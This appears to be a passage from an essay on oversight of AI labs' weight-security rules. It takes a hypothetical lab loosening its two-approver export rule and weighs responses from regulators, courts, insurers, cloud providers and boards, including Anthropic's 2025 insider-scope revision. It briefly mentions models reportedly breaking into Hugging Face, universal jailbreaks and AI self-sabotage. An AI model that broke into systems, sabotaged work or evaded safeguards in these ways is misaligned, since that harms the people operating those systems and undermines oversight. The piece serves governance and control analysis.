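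The FTC acts against unfair and deceptive practices, so it would have a case against the invented lab if the lab had told customers that two people approve every export. But the agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It must first obtain an order, and can then seek fines if the company breaks it. Facebook paid its $5 billion fine more than three years after it learned that Cambridge Analytica had its users' data.

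A state attorney general can move faster by asking a judge for a temporary restraining order, which courts sometimes grant within a day. She would have to show that serious harm was imminent, and a log entry with one approver and a plausible reason would not be enough. She would also need evidence such as the facilities team's statement that no data centre is moving.

Ordinary lawsuits take longer to prepare. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over how it tested its models, four months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The case is too recent to show what a court will order, and it concerns testing rather than who may access the weights.

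The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model and require its provider to restrict it or withdraw it from the market. The AI Act allowed fines for such models only from August 2026, so there is little enforcement to judge by. Withdrawing a model is also a poor remedy for a problem with an access rule, because it does not retrieve a stolen copy.

### SolarWinds and its security statement

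The SEC took SolarWinds to court over public claims about its access controls that may have been false. SolarWinds makes network-management software that many government agencies use. In December 2020 it disclosed that hackers, whom US officials linked to Russia, had hidden malicious code in its updates.

The SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. SolarWinds had told customers in a "Security Statement" on its website that it gave employees only the access their jobs required. The SEC alleged that SolarWinds in fact gave many employees broad administrative rights, and cited internal messages and presentations.

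Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case in July 2024. He ruled that a law on internal accounting controls does not cover cybersecurity controls, and that general boasts in press releases and blog posts were too vague to count as fraud. But he let the SEC pursue its fraud claims over the Security Statement, including what the company had written about access. The SEC permanently dropped those claims in November 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was false. The SEC said its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

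The ruling suggests that a published promise such as "two people approve every export" could support a fraud claim after entry 6, if investors relied on it and the lab knew it was no longer true. Lawyers have a reason to prefer a vaguer phrase like "we take security seriously", which could not support such a claim and would leave outsiders with less to check.

A permission log would make the facts much easier to prove. The SEC had to piece together SolarWinds' practices from internal documents, while entry 6 shows the rule, the date and who requested the change. But a log would not make a regulator persist with a case. The SolarWinds case ended five years after the attack was disclosed, and the SEC's leadership changed in that time.

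### Customers, investors and insurers

A US agency can normally end a contract for its own convenience, without proving that the supplier did anything wrong. It could suspend its use of the invented lab's models the day it learned of entry 6, but it might not want to if its staff depended on them or if the chief executive had loosened the rule as a favour to the government.

Governments can also misuse this leverage. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a federal court in California ruled in August 2026 that the Department of War had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by designating it a supply-chain risk. After such a case, a lab that had quarrelled with an agency could plausibly portray a complaint about its access rules as more retaliation.

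Business customers would probably learn of entry 6 from the next SOC 2 report, if at all. A customer can leave or claim damages if the lab breaks the contract, but few contracts probably mention approvals for weight exports. Tech Jacks Solutions advises companies whose contracts refer to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to confirm which version applies. If a contract incorporates whatever version is current, the lab can change its promise without the customer's consent. A customer such as a bank also worries more about its own data than about the lab's weights, and switching to another model costs it money.

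Shareholders have little formal power at Anthropic. Holders of its public shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote, according to the filing, as quoted by Lichtenberg. Amazon and Google hold shares that ordinarily carry no votes. Investors can still sell, and a falling share price would bother executives who own stock, but it would not interrupt an export.

Investors can also sue. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders who together own $2 million of a listed company's stock can ask a court to enforce that duty. The threshold is low, but directors can easily satisfy the duty, because the law protects them if they make an informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could approve. After the attack on SolarWinds, the company paid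 $26 million to settle one shareholder suit. A Delaware court dismissed another suit against the directors because the shareholders had not shown bad faith.

Insurers ask about access controls before they sell cyber insurance. In 2022 the US insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of the manufacturer International Control Services. The manufacturer had stated that it used multi-factor authentication, but Travelers alleged that the company used it only to protect its firewall. Within about two months, the two sides agreed to cancel the policy.

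The invented lab would run the same risk if it had told its insurer that two people approve every export. But an insurer has no reason to look at the log between renewals unless the policy requires the lab to report changes, and a lab with $10 billion in annual revenue could afford to lose its insurance.

### Cloud providers, rival labs and the public

The cloud provider that rents computers to the invented lab could block an outgoing transfer within minutes. Cloud companies have cut off customers quickly before, as when Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021 with about a day's notice. But the provider would see only that two terabytes were leaving for an unfamiliar address, not how many people had approved the export. Most large transfers are innocent, so it would need a list of approved destinations to pick out the bad one.

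Providers also have money at stake. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing disclosed $417 billion in future leases of computing power and infrastructure. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that several suppliers bought shares when Anthropic went public, including Google, which paid about $10 billion, and Broadcom, which paid about $1 billion. A supplier that cut off such a customer over a log entry could lose sales and damage its own investment.

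A rival lab that served as a witness would not see the text of entry 6. If it learned of the change some other way, it could alert a regulator or a newspaper, though it might prefer to loosen its own rules to keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* credits the company's first policy with encouraging others to adopt somewhat similar standards within months. A weaker standard could spread the same way. Rivals that agreed to punish one lab together might break competition law.

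The public would normally learn that a lab had loosened a rule only if the lab published the change or someone leaked it. People could then complain, cancel subscriptions or press legislators to act. Anthropic's published May 2025 revision shows how far that pressure went in one case.

### Anthropic's May 2025 revision

Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the scope of a security standard by changing a single footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The change took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before Anthropic activated the standard for a new model, Claude Opus 4.

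Anthropic (2026) calls the change a "minor revision" on the policy's history page. According to the changelog, the update "excludes both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" from the standard, which had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". An engineer who could request access to the systems that process the weights, and who had no link to a foreign state, therefore appears to have been in scope under the old standard but not the new one. The main text still listed "internal employees" among the attackers in scope, so a reader who skipped the footnote would have missed the exception.

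Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. The standard covered two dangers. The first was that a model might help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic thought this would require many people to have an unguarded model, and that they would more likely get one through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards generally, than through theft. It added that so few employees could steal the model that they did not affect the risk much. The second danger was AI that could do the work of a junior researcher. Anthropic's main worry there was sabotage by the AI itself, which does not depend on stolen weights.

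An outside safety researcher drew attention to the change on May 23, nine days after it took effect and one day after Anthropic activated the standard. He objected that thieves with other motives might steal a valuable model and let it spread. He also suspected that Anthropic had lowered the standard because it could not meet the old one, though he accepted that it might have complied through temporary measures. Outsiders could not determine whether his suspicion was right because they did not know how many employees had the relevant access.

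The journalist Garrison Lovely had just reported a different retreat by Anthropic, from its promise to define the next safety level before reaching the current one. In the comments on his *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), Lovely called the insider change the more significant of the two. When he asked about the policy in general, an Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company could update it "at any time", citing a defined procedure in which the chief executive and another officer propose changes and the board approves them after consulting the trust. If Anthropic followed that procedure for the footnote, the directors best placed to object had already approved the change.

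In November 2025, Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that an executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could have staff extract Claude's weights from the data centres that host them. He thought this put Anthropic in breach of its policy, which promised protection against corporate espionage.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, replied that the company applied the standard in every cloud environment without exceptions. Habryka reports that Clinton later answered his concern by pointing to the May revision. Another Anthropic employee agreed that the revision put this threat out of scope.

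On that reading, an "insider" does not have to work for Anthropic. Habryka had assumed there were 50 to 100 sophisticated insiders, and thought this would raise the number to between 2,000 and 3,000. The Anthropic employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, but offered to argue for clearer wording in the next version.

Anthropic has not restored the old scope. Its February 2026 rewrite dropped lists of required controls for future models as "overly rigid" and relies instead on arguments about the overall risk. The July 2026 changelog still lists the 2025 change and no reversal. Critics noticed the 2025 change quickly and argued about it in detail, but none of them could undo it. No US law required frontier labs to have such a policy in May 2025.

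### Outside groups that track edits

Anthropic makes such criticism easier by keeping old versions of its policy online, many with a "redline" that marks every edit. A company's summary of its own changes is less reliable. Lovely found that the main history page did not mention the abandoned promise about safety levels, although the redline showed it.

Several outside groups compare company policies over time. The Midas Project, a US nonprofit, uses a tracker called Watchtower to look for edits to AI companies' safety policies. ConductAtlas, which analyses individual provisions, noted that Anthropic had labelled one change to a capability threshold a "clarification" and therefore applied its earlier safety arguments to the new threshold without repeating the analysis. Longterm Wiki keeps a copy of the May 2025 announcement, and comparing the two could reveal any later edit to Anthropic's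 own page.

Tracking policy text is more useful when revisions are frequent. Anthropic issued versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 between April 2 and May 26, 2026, and Tech Jacks Solutions warned that a company that checks once a quarter could miss changes. A tracker that compares the text every day lets its readers learn of a change within 24 hours. It cannot detect the change in entry 6, because the invented lab changed its software and published nothing.

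### Responses agreed in advance

Deciding how to respond is often the slowest step, but a board can do much of it in advance. The independent directors could choose a few critical rules and agree on what happens when somebody loosens one. Engineers would then build that response into the key service.

| Response | At the invented lab | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic notice | The independent directors receive entry 6 as soon as the software records it | Notice takes minutes, not up to 24 hours |
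| Waiting period | The one-approver rule takes effect only after a fixed delay | Responders get that much extra time |
| Automatic reversion | The two-approver rule returns after 24 hours unless two independent directors confirm the change | Fewer exports can start under the looser rule |
| Automatic hold | The outside organisation with half of the decryption key refuses exports to unlisted destinations | Nobody has to decide during the export |

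If $D$ is the waiting period and $t_{\text{response}}$ is the sum of the five response times, the timing condition becomes

$$t_{\text{response}} < D + t_{\text{exploit}}.$$

The slow board needed 193 hours to act. Automatic notice reduces that to about 169 hours, so a waiting period of just over 125 hours (about five days) would let the board interrupt a 44-hour export. A board that needs 19 hours could interrupt the export without a waiting period, but 43 per cent of the file would already have been exported. A 24-hour waiting period would let this faster board act before the export began.

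Restoring the old rule is not enough on its own. An export that starts in the first hour will still be running when the old rule returns, and the key service will already have released the key. The lab would also have to stop transfers already in progress, which could leave an honest data-centre move half finished. A reasonable compromise is to let transfers to listed destinations continue and stop all others. The chief executive should not be able to add a destination to that list without someone else's approval.

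These measures would delay planned work only slightly, because the invented lab knows about a data-centre move weeks ahead and can request the looser rule early. Outages are less predictable, so the measures could slow urgent repairs. But engineers repairing a training cluster usually need access to the broken machines and rarely need to send the weights elsewhere, so emergency access covers most such repairs.

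A fire or flood that threatens the only copy of the weights would justify an exception to the wait. The independent directors could take turns being on call, and the director on duty could waive the wait with a signed reason that goes to the others immediately. That might take half an hour in the middle of the night. The chief executive could mislead or pressure the director on duty, so the waiver should cover only one destination and expire within hours.

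The list of critical rules has to stay short. If the lab loosens 100 rules a year and the directors must confirm each change, they will probably start approving changes without reading them. If they only have to confirm the changes that affect weight exports, helpful-only models or monitoring, and there are five of those a year, they can question every one.

The chief executive could also ask the board to abolish the waiting period. That request should itself be subject to the waiting period, so that he cannot remove the delay and export the weights on the same day.
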